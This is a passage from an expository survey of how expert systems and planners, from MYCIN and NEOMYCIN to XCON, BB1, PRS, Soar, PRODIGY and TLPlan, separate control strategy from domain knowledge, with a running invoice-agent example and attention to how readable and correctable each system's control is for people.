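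This took more than one version of NEOMYCIN. In the 1981 system, screening rules still used backward chaining, for example when NEOMYCIN asked whether Mike's immune system was weakened before asking about leukaemia. According to an editor's note to the paper's reprint, metarules later took over this job too. Clancey and Letsinger say that NEOMYCIN essentially chains backwards through its strategic rules, so backward chaining had moved from the object level to the meta level.

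The result is strong evidence against the common belief that an expert system's inference engine contains the control and its knowledge base contains only domain knowledge. If that were true of MYCIN, there would have been no diagnostic procedure to extract from its medical rules. MYCIN did separate a general method of inference from everything else, but that method was only a small part of the control, and the part that a doctor would recognise as strategy was in the medical rules.

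### The order of the metarules

Clancey acknowledges that NEOMYCIN's strategy was not fully explicit. The program tries the metarules for a task in a fixed order, and the knowledge base mostly doesn't record the reason for that order. Sometimes the order expresses a preference between alternative methods and sometimes it gives the steps of a procedure, and a reader can't always tell which from the metarules.

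In Clancey's example, NEOMYCIN has considered tuberculous meningitis and could next consider either a sibling, such as fungal meningitis, or a child, which is a more specific form of the tuberculous disease. It considers siblings first because of how the metarules are ordered. Clancey asks why siblings should come first, but the program contains no reason for the order. In another group of metarules, which select the kind of evidence to ask about, the order is arbitrary. Clancey had no theory for ranking kinds of evidence, so he had nothing to put into a higher level of rules.

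NEOMYCIN's metarules don't state the reasons for their own order. The order of clauses in MYCIN's rules and of lines in a Prolog program had the same problem, but in NEOMYCIN it was much smaller, because anyone questioning the order has about 75 general rules to examine instead of hundreds of medical ones. Another level of metarules could state the reasons, as Davis's design allowed, but those rules would need an order too. At some point the program has to rely on an order that its designers simply chose, so not all control can be written down.

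### Scores on the three tests

| System | Written apart | Independent in effect | Protected from change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | No, except for the general method of inference | No | By default |
| MYCIN with TEIRESIAS | Partly: the metarules are separate, but most combine strategy with medicine | No | By default |
| CENTAUR | Partly: control steps have labels, but each disease has its own copy | No | By default |
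| NEOMYCIN | Yes, except for the reasons behind the order of the metarules | Partly: new diseases need no new metarules, but strategy can affect the diagnosis | By default |

Independence in effect is the hardest of the three tests for these systems. MYCIN comes fairly close to passing it, despite its tangled rules, because it tries every relevant rule, and for most rules a different order changes only the order of the questions. But some rules depend on what MYCIN has already concluded. One such rule suggests two types of slow-growing organism if it is still unknown whether the organism can grow in oxygen and the laboratory took the culture more than two days ago. This rule makes sense only as a last resort. If MYCIN tried it first, the organism's ability to grow in oxygen would always be unknown, and the rule would add evidence that the other rules might have made unnecessary. Prolog's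 `not` has the same problem when a programmer moves it.

TEIRESIAS adds another way for control to change a diagnosis. Davis and Buchanan stress that a metarule concerns whether a medical rule is likely to be useful, not whether it is true. Separating the two questions is right in principle, but one of their metarules assigns complete certainty to the conclusion that a group of rules will not be useful, and MYCIN then drops those rules from its list. If the metarule is wrong about a particular patient, MYCIN loses evidence that it would otherwise have counted.

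NEOMYCIN takes this further by not trying to collect all the evidence. In preliminary runs it gave results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions, but Clancey and Letsinger had not yet made a full comparison.

The screening metarule also breaks Pratt's condition that control may test values but never set them, because it concludes that a patient has not had neurosurgery. This conclusion is safe, since it follows from the facts about surgery. NEOMYCIN can also make a related but less safe inference, that a patient has had no surgery if the patient has had none of the kinds listed in the knowledge base. If the list contained only neurosurgery and cardiac surgery, that conclusion would be false for a patient whose appendix had been removed. Adding a third kind of operation to the medical facts would change what the metarules conclude.

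When someone adds a new type of infection to NEOMYCIN, its existing metarules will search it correctly. But a new strategy often requires new facts. Before NEOMYCIN can check common causes ahead of rare but serious ones, someone has to sort each disease's causes into those two groups.

All four systems pass the test of protection, more or less by accident. Their medical rules draw conclusions about a patient and have no means of editing other rules, and the user supplies answers to specific questions. A doctor who typed "ignore the screening rule" as an answer would have no effect on the screening rule. (An honest mistake can still mislead the meta level: a wrong "no" to the question about surgery rules out neurosurgery with complete certainty.)

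Writing the strategy separately provided none of this protection. If anything, explicit rules are easier for a program to alter than an order hidden in clauses. Davis and Buchanan wanted MYCIN's rules to serve as data as well as instructions, so that programs could take them apart, summarise them and reason about them. Clancey draws a parallel with EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for finding new rules of thumb. Lenat broke EURISKO's rules into small, explicit parts for the same reason that Clancey separated NEOMYCIN's, so that they could be inspected. EURISKO made use of this to modify its own rules.

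## What separation gained and cost in expert systems

People who wrote control knowledge separately from domain knowledge expected their programs to be easier to explain, reuse and maintain. In some cases researchers demonstrated a benefit by building a program that had it, but in others they only argued that the benefit should follow. Measurements that compare a separated program with an unseparated one are rare, and the clearest of them shows a disadvantage of separation.

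### Explaining a question

A doctor could respond to any of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. MYCIN then displayed the rule it was trying to apply, and typing WHY again led up to the goals the rule served. These explanations couldn't cover the choices people had made when they wrote the rules. Under one rule, diplococcus may be the cause of an infection if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. Like the surgery clause in the neurosurgery rule, the age condition only prevents a pointless question (whether a child is an alcoholic), but nothing in the rule distinguishes it from the alcoholism condition, which is evidence for the diagnosis.

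The same gap undermined GUIDON, the tutoring program that Clancey built on MYCIN's rules. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes a session in which a student suggests that the bacterium Neisseria is causing an infection and cites the patient's age, 34. GUIDON replies that the age is not evidence for Neisseria, although MYCIN has a rule linking Neisseria to patients between 15 and 55. The rule has other conditions that MYCIN has not yet evaluated, because MYCIN works down from infection to bacterial meningitis before it considers organisms. The student's hypothesis was reasonable but early, and GUIDON would have rejected any evidence for it.

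NEOMYCIN could explain its strategy because its metarules stated that strategy. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, describe an explanation program that used these metarules. In one consultation, NEOMYCIN asks whether the patient has had seizures. The user can learn that the question tests the hypothesis of meningitis, and can see which metarule selected meningitis as the disease to pursue. MYCIN could not have given this explanation because it had no concept of a hypothesis to focus on. The explanation program also leaves out routine steps and mentions a task mainly when the focus changes, for example from a list of diseases to one of them.

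Hasling, in *Abstract Explanations of Strategy in a Diagnostic Consultation System*, distinguishes concrete explanations, which refer to the current case ("seizures would support meningitis"), from abstract ones, which state a general principle ("look for evidence that bears on the current hypothesis"). NEOMYCIN's metarules refer to hypotheses in general, so they already contain such principles.

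The same metarules could help interpret a student's questions. David Wilkins's program ODYSSEUS took the questions a student had asked about a patient and worked out which tasks and hypotheses could have led to them. In one example, it found three possible reasons for a question about fever. Clancey's group was still evaluating ODYSSEUS in 1986, using artificial students made by altering NEOMYCIN.

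These demonstrations show that NEOMYCIN could produce explanations that MYCIN could not, but not how much the explanations helped people. The demand for explanations was well established, since 200 physicians surveyed by the MYCIN project ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a consultation program.

Even a good account of strategy doesn't explain why a medical rule is sound. One of MYCIN's rules excludes the antibiotic tetracycline if the patient is under seven, because the drug binds to growing teeth and bones and discolours them. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when tetracycline is the only drug available and the child might die without it. Clancey calls such reasons "support" knowledge, and mostly left them out of NEOMYCIN to concentrate on strategy and the structure of the medical facts.

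William Swartout took a different approach in XPLAIN, a system of the early 1980s. An automatic program writer built an adviser on doses of the heart drug digitalis from a model of the medical facts and general principles of treatment, and recorded its design decisions. The adviser could then explain that it reduced the dose for a patient with high calcium because calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. Swartout concluded that a program needs access to the knowledge behind its design to justify what it does. In ordinary programming, most of that knowledge stays in the programmer's head, though metarules preserve the part that concerns strategy.

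### Reuse outside medicine

MYCIN's developers had already reused its inference engine. They removed the medical knowledge, called what was left EMYCIN, and used it to build programs in other fields, including SACON, which advised engineers on analysing structures. GUIDON's 200 or so teaching rules, written for medical cases, could also be used to discuss SACON's engineering problems after about an hour of adjustments.

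HERACLES, the general version of NEOMYCIN, retained that program's whole diagnostic procedure of 29 tasks, whereas EMYCIN contained only a general method of inference. The metarules refer to the subject through about 170 relations, such as "is caused by" and "is a type of". Clancey and Tim Thompson used HERACLES to build CASTER, which diagnoses faults in metal cast in sand moulds. If a piece of cast iron has shrinkage cavities, CASTER checks whether the mould leaked or the supply of metal was cut off, and then traces the fault to a stage of manufacture, such as the design of the pattern.

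CASTER is good evidence that a procedure extracted from medical rules could work in another field. But it is a single case, and the designer of HERACLES helped build it, so it is weak evidence of how easily someone else could have done the same. Clancey described HERACLES at the time as an idea that was still evolving. HERACLES suits problems in which the program selects from known solutions, as a doctor selects from known diseases, and even then an engineer might have to alter the metarules or define new relations.

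EMYCIN had similar limits. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the concluding chapter of the MYCIN project's account, the developers abandoned the EMYCIN approach for choosing combinations of drugs and for two programs that needed tight control over the order of steps. Reichgelt and van Harmelen's *Criteria for Choosing Representation Languages and Control Regimes for Expert Systems* reports that many users of such general-purpose "shells" were dissatisfied. The inference engine and the way of representing knowledge that had worked in one application often didn't suit another.

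### Maintaining XCON

The best evidence on maintenance comes from XCON, originally called R1, a program that mixed the object and meta levels. It configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation by taking a customer's order, adding any missing parts and working out where each part should go. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. Wright (1993) gives Digital's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge changed each year, and calls the effort of keeping the rules consistent and up to date the program's most serious drawback.

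By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, according to the university lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Soloway and colleagues judged its performance satisfactory but found that the program was becoming harder to change.

Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, explains how control knowledge got into the rules. One rule, slightly shortened, reads like this:

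```
IF    the current context is "assign a power supply"
AND   a module of a certain kind is in a known place in a cabinet
AND   that cabinet has room for a power supply
AND   no power supply is available
AND   the voltage and frequency are known
THEN  find a matching power supply and add it to the order
```

The first condition is control knowledge, because it restricts the rule to one stage of the work. The other conditions are about the computer. Readers have to infer that such a module needs a power supply from the instruction to add one, because the rule doesn't state this as a fact.

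XCON's developers wrote it in OPS5, a language in which any rule can run once its conditions match. If several rules match, OPS5 uses a built-in procedure to choose between them. This works well when the order of steps matters little, but configuring a computer requires a definite order. The context conditions provided most of that order, well enough that XCON hardly ever had to undo a decision. For finer control, developers used various tricks, such as giving a rule priority by adding a condition that is always true, since OPS5 tends to prefer rules with more conditions. A later reader could easily mistake such a condition for a hardware requirement.

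Neumann, drawing on the analysis by Soloway and colleagues, reports that developers found it increasingly hard to make the rules run in the right order. Some rules also served more than one situation, so a developer who changed one couldn't be sure of its original purpose.

Digital responded by rewriting XCON in a new language, RIME. Developers now assigned each rule to a "problem space", which corresponds to a subtask, and gave each problem space a method. In a simplified version of one method, the program proposes operations, eliminates the unsuitable ones, applies what is left, and evaluates whether to repeat these steps or move on. RIME supplied the rules that kept the steps in sequence, so developers no longer had to enforce it themselves. It also provided templates that limited the kinds of rule they could write. This design resembles CENTAUR's labelled control steps more than NEOMYCIN's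 general metarules, because XCON's rules were still about computers but each had a marked place in an explicit procedure.

Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to ease maintenance while Digital was still writing the new version, so their assessment is a forecast rather than a before-and-after comparison. XCON's history is strong evidence that hidden control makes a large program hard to change, but weaker evidence that separation solves the problem. Digital's database listed about 20,000 parts, and new products would have required constant editing however the developers had arranged the control.

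In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN project also predicted that separating types of knowledge would make a knowledge base easier to build and maintain, a belief based on "limited experience" with NEOMYCIN, CENTAUR and two other programs.

*Knowledge Acquisition for Configuration Tasks* (Ramachandran and Gil, 1999) describes EXPECT, a later tool that uses an explicit description of a problem-solving method to find gaps in a knowledge base. One such method, propose-and-revise, proposes a design, checks it against constraints and revises it if it violates any. With this description, a tool can detect when someone has added a constraint without a way to repair violations, and prompt them for one. XCON's original rules included no separate description of the method for a tool to check against.

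### Whether people could predict the programs

There is little evidence that a readable strategy helps people predict what a program will do next, though it ought to. In *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy*, Clancey (1985) judged NEOMYCIN by whether its model of diagnosis was sufficient for tasks such as giving advice and teaching, and whether the model was plausible given the nature of the task and the limits of human reasoning. Neither standard tests whether a person who has read the metarules can predict NEOMYCIN's next question.

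A simple, direct test would have been to show doctors the first half of a consultation, give only some of them the metarules, and ask them all to predict the next question. Neither the Stanford group nor Digital seems to have done this. XCON's accuracy figures are no substitute, because a program can nearly always be right and still surprise its developers whenever they change a rule.

It isn't obvious whether MYCIN's or NEOMYCIN's next question would be easier to predict. NEOMYCIN pursues one hypothesis at a time, which gives an observer some basis for guessing, but it changes direction after a surprising finding. MYCIN asked its questions in a partly arbitrary order, but that order stayed much the same. Someone who had seen many of MYCIN's consultations might therefore predict its next question better than a reader of the metarules could predict NEOMYCIN's. The metarules should help more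 with unfamiliar cases and newly added diseases, where past consultations are a poor guide.

The nearest thing to evidence is that XCON's developers had trouble with the order of its rules. Although they knew the program better than anyone, they found its behaviour hard to predict after a change. But this is their own report, and there was no version of XCON with separate object and meta levels for comparison.

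### What separation cost

The first drawback was the work of finding a strategy to write down. In 1980 Clancey and Letsinger began recording interviews and classes with Tim Beckett, a doctor known at Stanford as a good teacher. Beckett could state general principles of diagnosis, such as asking broad questions before narrowing down, and this made NEOMYCIN possible. Clancey acknowledges that Beckett was a fortunate choice. Experts often can't describe their strategy because much of it has become automatic. Gruber, who built a program to help with such interviews, treats acquiring strategic knowledge from people as a research problem in itself.

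Adding to the strategy also took work, because a new metarule usually required new medical facts. For example, one metarule applies to findings so serious that the diagnosis must always explain them, so someone had to mark those findings.

The second drawback was slower execution. NEOMYCIN's developers had written the conditions of its metarules in the programming language Lisp, which people could read but other programs could not easily analyse. Clancey and Conrad Bock rewrote these conditions in MRS, the logic-based system that Genesereth helped to develop. Bock also rewrote the interpreter, the program that runs the metarules, as MRS rules. This made NEOMYCIN about ten times slower. It also made the procedure too obscure to read or maintain, which defeated the purpose of making more of the control explicit. The developers went back to the original interpreter but kept a variant of MRS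 for the conditions, which they compiled into Lisp to restore the speed.

The problem was not confined to NEOMYCIN. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, judged that programs which reasoned in small steps from explicitly represented facts were usually too slow for large practical applications. (Some later programs that learned their own control rules also slowed down as the rules accumulated.)

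Checking for metarules also slowed MYCIN. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls this "a high price to pay" in a program that will try every relevant rule anyway. The one or two metarules that made good medical sense could be "compiled out" by putting the medical rules, or the clauses within them, in the right order by hand.

Compiling by hand and compiling automatically have very different effects on oversight. HERACLES compiled its metarules automatically, and people could still read and edit the originals while the computer ran the compiled version. Moving MYCIN's metarules into the medical rules by hand would have left no separate statement of the strategy. Clancey observes that compiling NEOMYCIN's procedure together with its medical knowledge would produce something very similar to MYCIN's rules. MYCIN's rules were therefore like compiled code, although nobody had ever written out the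 procedure separately.

### The interaction hypothesis

The main theoretical objection to separation is that it can never be complete. In *Generic Tasks for Knowledge-Based Reasoning*, Bylander and Chandrasekaran (1987) argue for the interaction hypothesis, which holds that how people represent knowledge depends strongly on the problem they want to solve and the inference strategy they intend to use. If it is correct, designers can't write a neutral set of facts first and later combine it with whatever strategy they like.

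NEOMYCIN's own list of diseases supports the hypothesis. Everything in the list may be true, but its intended use determined how detailed it is. The list doesn't divide viral meningitis into types because doctors treat them all the same way, "with a lot of aspirin and orange juice". A program for tracing an outbreak would need to record which virus each patient had.

GUIDON's mistake about Neisseria is further evidence, because it arose when Clancey put MYCIN's rules to a second use. A consultation program can work without a record of which conditions in a rule are evidence and which only prevent pointless questions, but a tutoring program needs that record. Clancey drew a similar lesson in 1986, before Bylander and Chandrasekaran's paper appeared, that each new use of a representation requires new distinctions. NEOMYCIN could make a diagnosis without the reasons for the order of its metarules,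 but a teaching program needed those reasons to explain NEOMYCIN's strategy.

So Clancey accepted much of the premise but still thought separation worthwhile. The relations that metarules use may get their meaning from diagnosis, but people can still write them down, inspect them and use them for other diagnostic problems, as they did in CASTER. However, CASTER is weak evidence against the interaction hypothesis because it performed the same kind of task as NEOMYCIN. Its builders also had to organise faults by stage of manufacture, whereas NEOMYCIN organised diseases by what had gone wrong in the nervous system.

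Chandrasekaran's group responded to the problem by building a separate tool for each "generic task", such as classification or a certain kind of planning. Each tool combined a form of control with a matching way of organising knowledge. Reichgelt and van Harmelen agreed that different tasks need different forms of control, but noted that the group had not yet produced a complete catalogue of generic tasks.

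KADS, a method developed at the University of Amsterdam for designing expert systems, divides a program's knowledge into layers. The domain layer contains facts, for example that meningitis is a kind of infection and that a stiff neck is a sign of it. The inference layer describes the basic steps of reasoning, such as selecting a hypothesis and finding evidence for it. The task layer determines the order of these steps and when to repeat them. The inference layer refers to roles such as "hypothesis" and "evidence", and a separate mapping specifies that diseases can serve as hypotheses and symptoms as evidence.

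KADS's developers accepted that how knowledge is used affects how it is represented, but they thought the effect was limited enough that people could describe the layers separately. Much of this dependence on use is then in the mapping between the layers, where a designer can see and change it. Some remains in the domain layer, because someone still has to choose whether to include the types of viral meningitis.

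The interaction hypothesis is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that the levels are independent in effect than to writing them separately. The company with the invoice agent can keep its checking strategy in one file and its supplier records in another, even if the records were designed for that strategy. But the records may not support a new strategy. If the bookkeeper wants the agent to query every account number changed in the past month, and the records contain only the current numbers, someone will first have to add the dates of the changes.

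## Systems that choose or learn their next step

NEOMYCIN tried its metarules in an order its designers had fixed. Other systems of the 1980s and 1990s chose each step while they ran, by reasoning about the available steps. Some also learned new control knowledge from experience. This made them more flexible, but people had to look for the reasons behind a step in places that changed as the system worked.

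### Recommending a task in MRS

In Genesereth's architecture, which MRS implemented, control knowledge consists of logical sentences about tasks. The central one makes a task "recommended" if it is applicable and no other applicable task is preferred to it. Programmers add sentences about when tasks are applicable and which to prefer.

Suppose the invoice agent runs on MRS and needs to establish that an account number is genuine. Its knowledge base has a rule for proving this from old payments, so working backwards through that rule is applicable. The bookkeeper could also answer the question, so asking the bookkeeper is applicable too. Genesereth's preference for reasoning before asking the user means that only the first task is recommended, and the scheduler performs it. If the old payments answer the question, the agent doesn't ask the bookkeeper.

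The programmer doesn't have to rank every pair of tasks. If no sentence states a preference between two applicable tasks, both are recommended and the scheduler may take either. This helps oversight because an order that no MRS sentence mentions wasn't chosen by anyone, whereas the order of lines in a Prolog program may be deliberate.

Genesereth's example of using this freedom is DART, a program that diagnosed faults in computer hardware. Its developers first wrote down facts about digital electronics and the circuit being diagnosed, and let a general inference procedure search them for useful tests. They then added control sentences to make the search efficient. Finally, they compiled many of the sentences into the inference procedure, partly by hand, to save time.

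The scheduler also needs correct information about the object level. Genesereth offers three ways to supply it. The meta level can predict each action's effects from a model, inspect the object level's database when needed, or rely on object-level actions to report what they have done. All three are forms of monitoring, and with the third, the meta level's information is only as reliable as the actions' reports.

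### BB1's control plan

BB1, a blackboard system developed by Barbara Hayes-Roth's group at Stanford, kept its strategy in a plan that it revised as it worked. In a blackboard system, independent modules called knowledge sources read and write partial results in a shared store. BB1 had one blackboard for the problem and another for control. Some knowledge sources worked on the problem, and others added or removed priorities on the control blackboard.

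BB1 kept both kinds of action on a single agenda. On each cycle, it carried out the scheduled action, added any actions the result triggered, rated every action on the agenda against the current control plan, and scheduled the highest-rated one.

Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, follow this process in PROTEAN, a BB1 program that worked out the shapes of proteins. At cycle 27, the action with the highest rating was to "yoke" two helices, which means using the constraints between them to narrow down their positions. It had a rating of 196, but PROTEAN could not yet do it because helix 3 had no position relative to helix 1, the fixed reference point. The best action it could carry out, with a rating of 92, was to anchor helix 2 to helix 1. The next few cycles went like this:

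| Cycle | Action | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Anchor helix 2 to helix 1 | Object |
| 28–29 | Add two priorities: reduce the possible positions of helix 2, and get helix 3 anchored | Meta |
| 30 | Anchor helix 3 to helix 1 | Object |
| 31 | Remove the priority for helix 3 | Meta |
| 32 | Take a sample of helix 2's possible positions | Object |
| 33 | Remove the priority for helix 2 | Meta |
| 34 | Yoke helices 2 and 3 | Object |

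One of the new priorities came from the blocked action, and the other arose because anchoring helix 2 had unexpectedly left far too many possible positions. A fixed procedure would have had to include a step for each interruption.

PROTEAN's control blackboard showed why it anchored helix 3 at cycle 30. *Application of the BB1 blackboard control architecture to arrangement-assembly tasks* (Hayes-Roth, Johnson and colleagues, 1986) reports that BB1 systems could explain their actions in terms of their strategy and could learn new strategy knowledge. PROTEAN's actions would have been harder to predict than to explain, because its priorities depended on results that nobody had yet seen.

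Half of these eight cycles were spent on control. The proportion was higher at the start of the run, and PROTEAN didn't take its first object-level action until cycle 5. These counts don't measure control's net effect on computation, because one well-chosen action may save many bad ones. Johnson and Hayes-Roth cite evidence that BB1's control reasoning saved more computation than it used.

BB1 defined its levels separately but did not give control protected status. In PROTEAN, control actions ran first only because an entry on the control blackboard gave them priority, and control knowledge sources could change that blackboard.

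### Plans about plans

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987, was for agents that must act while their surroundings change. Its developers at SRI International, a research institute in California, used it to control a mobile robot and to diagnose faults in the space shuttle's thrusters. PRS held a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a library of ready-made plans, and a list of the plans it was committed to.

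A cycle of the invoice agent under PRS would run as follows:

1. A new belief arrives: the account number on Harrow Paper's invoice differs from the one on file.
2. The interpreter finds two plans that apply, one to search last year's invoices and one to have a colleague telephone Harrow.
3. It adds a further belief, that these two plans are applicable.
4. That belief triggers a meta-level plan, which chooses the free option unless the invoice is due within two days.
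5. No other meta-level plan applies, so the interpreter commits to the search and carries out its first step.

If no meta-level plan had applied at step 4, PRS would have picked one of the two at random. If several meta-level plans had applied, a higher-level plan could have chosen among them.

Meta-level plans have the same format as ordinary ones and run on the same interpreter. The interpreter does only a small, bounded amount of work between steps, so even during a long deliberation about strategy, the agent can notice an urgent event, such as the bank freezing the account, and interrupt the deliberation just as it would a telephone call.

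The developers based many of PRS's plans for the shuttle on NASA's written malfunction procedures, so flight controllers could compare those plans with a manual they already used. They could also correct how PRS chose between two plans by editing the meta-level plan, without changing either of the two. PRS did not write new plans for itself, so it ran the same library that people had checked.

### Soar's impasses

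Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed as a general model of intelligence, starts reasoning about its own choices only when it can't make one, so it has no permanent meta level.

Soar stores all its long-term knowledge as if–then rules in a single memory. On each cycle, every rule that matches the situation runs, and some propose actions or add preferences between them. When no more rules match, a fixed procedure adds up the preferences. If they favour one action, Soar takes it. Otherwise, Soar reaches an impasse and automatically creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse.

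For example, the rules might propose that the invoice agent check the account number or the arithmetic, without preferring either. In Soar, this is a tie. In the subgoal, Soar uses the same rule memory to choose between the two checks. One rule estimates that paying the wrong account would lose £1,240, and another estimates that an error in the sum would lose a few pounds. The resulting preference for checking the account number breaks the tie and ends the subgoal.

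In Soar, the object level and meta level are different moments in reasoning. Soar stores rules for both levels in the same memory and format, whether they concern invoices or choosing between checks, and one rule can serve at both levels. Similarly, some agents use one language model both to assign work and to carry it out. A person watching Soar run can still see when it is deliberating about its own choices and what the difficulty was.

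### Chunking

Soar learns by a process called chunking. When a subgoal produces a result, Soar traces which facts from before the impasse the result depended on, and builds a new rule with those facts as its conditions and the result as its action. After the tie over the invoice, the new rule might read:

```
IF    checking the account number is possible
AND   checking the arithmetic is possible
AND   the account number differs from the one on file
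THEN  prefer checking the account number
```

On the next such invoice, this rule runs with the others, so no tie arises and Soar creates no subgoal. Soar's developers tested the effect on part of XCON's configuration task. With little built-in control knowledge, Soar needed about 1,700 decisions to solve a problem, and fewer than ten to solve it again after learning.

The new rule removes the deliberation as well as the delay. It omits the estimates of £1,240 and a few pounds and, like Davis's metarule about pelvic abscesses, preserves the order of the checks but not the reason for it. This makes the system's handling of the hundredth invoice harder to understand than its handling of the first.

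A chunk is still readable, and this one is recognisably about control. Other impasses arise because Soar has chosen an action but doesn't know how to carry it out, and the chunks they produce are rules about the task. Over time, both kinds of rule accumulate in the same memory, and most of them were not written by a person.

### Learning control rules in PRODIGY

PRODIGY, a planner from Carnegie Mellon University, kept learned control knowledge in explicit rules, separate from its descriptions of actions. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. *Designing an Integrated Architecture* (Carbonell, Gil and colleagues, 1990) lists four decisions that PRODIGY makes repeatedly: which point in the search to continue from, which goal to work on, which action to use, and which objects to apply it to. At each decision, control rules can select some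 options, reject others, and rank the rest. If no rule applies, PRODIGY chooses quickly and arbitrarily, and treats extensive backtracking as a sign that it needs to learn a rule.

*Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) gives two rules for a drilling workshop. If two parts need holes and one is already in the drill press, PRODIGY should prefer to work on that part first. If PRODIGY needs a spot drill and one is already mounted, it should select the mounted drill and ignore the others.

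The preference rule only changes the order of search, so PRODIGY can still reach every plan. The selection rule permanently removes options, and Veloso and colleagues warn that such rules can prune away a solution. Selecting the mounted drill is safe as long as all spot drills are identical. If the workshop later bought a special drill for hard steel and someone added it to the action descriptions, the old rule could exclude the only drill that would work.

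PRODIGY could learn rules like these by explanation-based learning. After attempting a problem, it picked out an instructive decision, such as one that led to a dead end, and used its knowledge of the domain and of its own search procedure to prove why the decision had that result. With the two parts, for example, starting on the second would mean taking the first out of the press and later putting it back. PRODIGY then dropped the details that were irrelevant to the proof and made the rest into a rule.

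### When a learned rule isn't worth having

A correct rule can still slow a planner down, because the planner has to test the rule's conditions every time it might apply. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, made this the criterion for keeping a rule: its total savings must exceed the total cost of testing it. Per test, the net benefit is

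utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of testing it.

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds of search whenever it applies, takes 10 milliseconds to test, and applies once in every 50 tests. It saves 4 milliseconds per test on average and costs 10, so PRODIGY would be faster without it. Researchers call this the utility problem. (The same comparison of benefit with cost can be made for a single step of thinking.)

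PRODIGY estimated how much time each new rule would save, measured how much time the rule took up during later problems, and deleted rules that lost time overall. Zito-Wolf (1991), reviewing Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20 per cent of the rules it generated. Minton tested it on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling a machine shop. The remaining rules made PRODIGY two to three times faster, which was close to the gain from hand-written rules. PRODIGY learned most of the useful rules from failures and from goals that interfered with each other.

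The result depended heavily on the choice of problems. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (Etzioni, 1990) showed that the method sped up planning only where it could find explanations that were not recursive. The STATIC program matched the method's performance in all three of Minton's domains by analysing the descriptions of actions, without solving any practice problems. *STATIC* (Etzioni, 1991) reports that the program acquired its control knowledge 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY's learner and produced up to three times the speedup.

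Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, found that PRODIGY's learning could make the planner up to ten times slower than it was with no learned rules. They trace the problem to two shortcuts. PRODIGY estimated the time each rule saved from a single example, and it treated rules as if they did not affect one another. If two rules prune the same useless branch, for instance, PRODIGY counts the time saved twice.

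Gratch and DeJong's system, COMPOSER, tests a candidate rule on each practice problem without following it. It records how much search the rule would have avoided, and adopts the rule only once the evidence for a net benefit reaches a set level of confidence. They compared COMPOSER with four other criteria for accepting rules, giving every system the same rule generator. After 100 training problems, COMPOSER's planners were the fastest in all three domains. In one domain it adopted no rules, apparently because none would have helped, while three of the other methods kept a single time-consuming rule that caused most of their slowdown. COMPOSER had difficulty evaluating preferences, because a preference can send the planner down a path that it did not explore in the recorded run.

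Learning could also slow Soar down. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom showed in 1990 that the work of matching some chunks (learned rules) grew exponentially with the number of conditions, and proposed limiting what rules could express so that matching stayed fast. Robert Doorenbos later developed a faster matching method, which allowed several Soar programs to learn more than 100,000 rules each without slowing down much. That is still far too many rules for a person to read.

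### Control written as temporal logic

Other researchers left the control knowledge to people. TLPlan, by Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza, and TALplanner, by Patrick Doherty and Jonas Kvarnström, take two separate inputs. One describes the actions. The other consists of formulas in temporal logic, a logic with terms such as "always" and "next", and describes what a sensible plan looks like. A formula for delivering parcels might be:

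```
always, for every parcel P and place X:
  IF    P is at X  AND  the goal is for P to be at X
  THEN  in the next state, P is at X
```

The formula requires that a delivered parcel stay where it is. TLPlan builds plans forwards from the starting situation, and at each state it works out what the formula requires of the next one. Suppose parcel A is in Leeds, where it belongs, with an empty truck beside it, and parcel B is in York, waiting for delivery to Leeds. The formula now requires that A be in Leeds in the next state and that the whole formula continue to hold from then on. Loading A onto the truck produces a state in which A no longer counts as being in Leeds, so TLPlan discards that state and every plan that begins that way. Driving to York breaks no requirement, so the search continues from there.

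With nine delivered parcels beside the truck, the formula would remove nine useless choices at that state. The reduction multiplies over a long plan, because each removed choice would have led to many more.

A mistaken formula can't make TLPlan accept a plan that doesn't work, because the action descriptions alone determine what each action does and when it is possible. This is like the guarantee for pure Prolog programs. But a mistaken formula can make TLPlan miss plans. For example, if A were stacked on top of a parcel that had to leave Leeds, the formula would rule out every solution. Many such errors are easy to diagnose, because if the planner finds no solution to a small problem, a person can remove the formulas one at a time until it does.

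TALplanner took the top award among planners with hand-written control knowledge in the 2000 international competition. In the 2002 competition, according to the organisers, Derek Long and Maria Fox, TLPlan solved all 894 problems it attempted and TALplanner solved all 610 it attempted. LPG, the most successful fully automatic planner, solved 372 of 428. The comparison favours TLPlan and TALplanner because their developers had studied each domain and written advice for it, and the competition did not account for that work. The results are still strong evidence that a control policy can be both readable on its own and fast to apply. TALplanner also analyses its formulas before planning and converts some of them into extra conditions on actions, which saves time while leaving the originals for people to edit.

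A permission can be written in the same form as advice. For the invoice agent, a formula could require that in every state, any payment above £5,000 has a person's approval. The planner would then produce only plans that respect the limit according to its description of the world. The limit would fail if that description were wrong, for instance by recording a forged approval as real.

### Correcting a system that has learned

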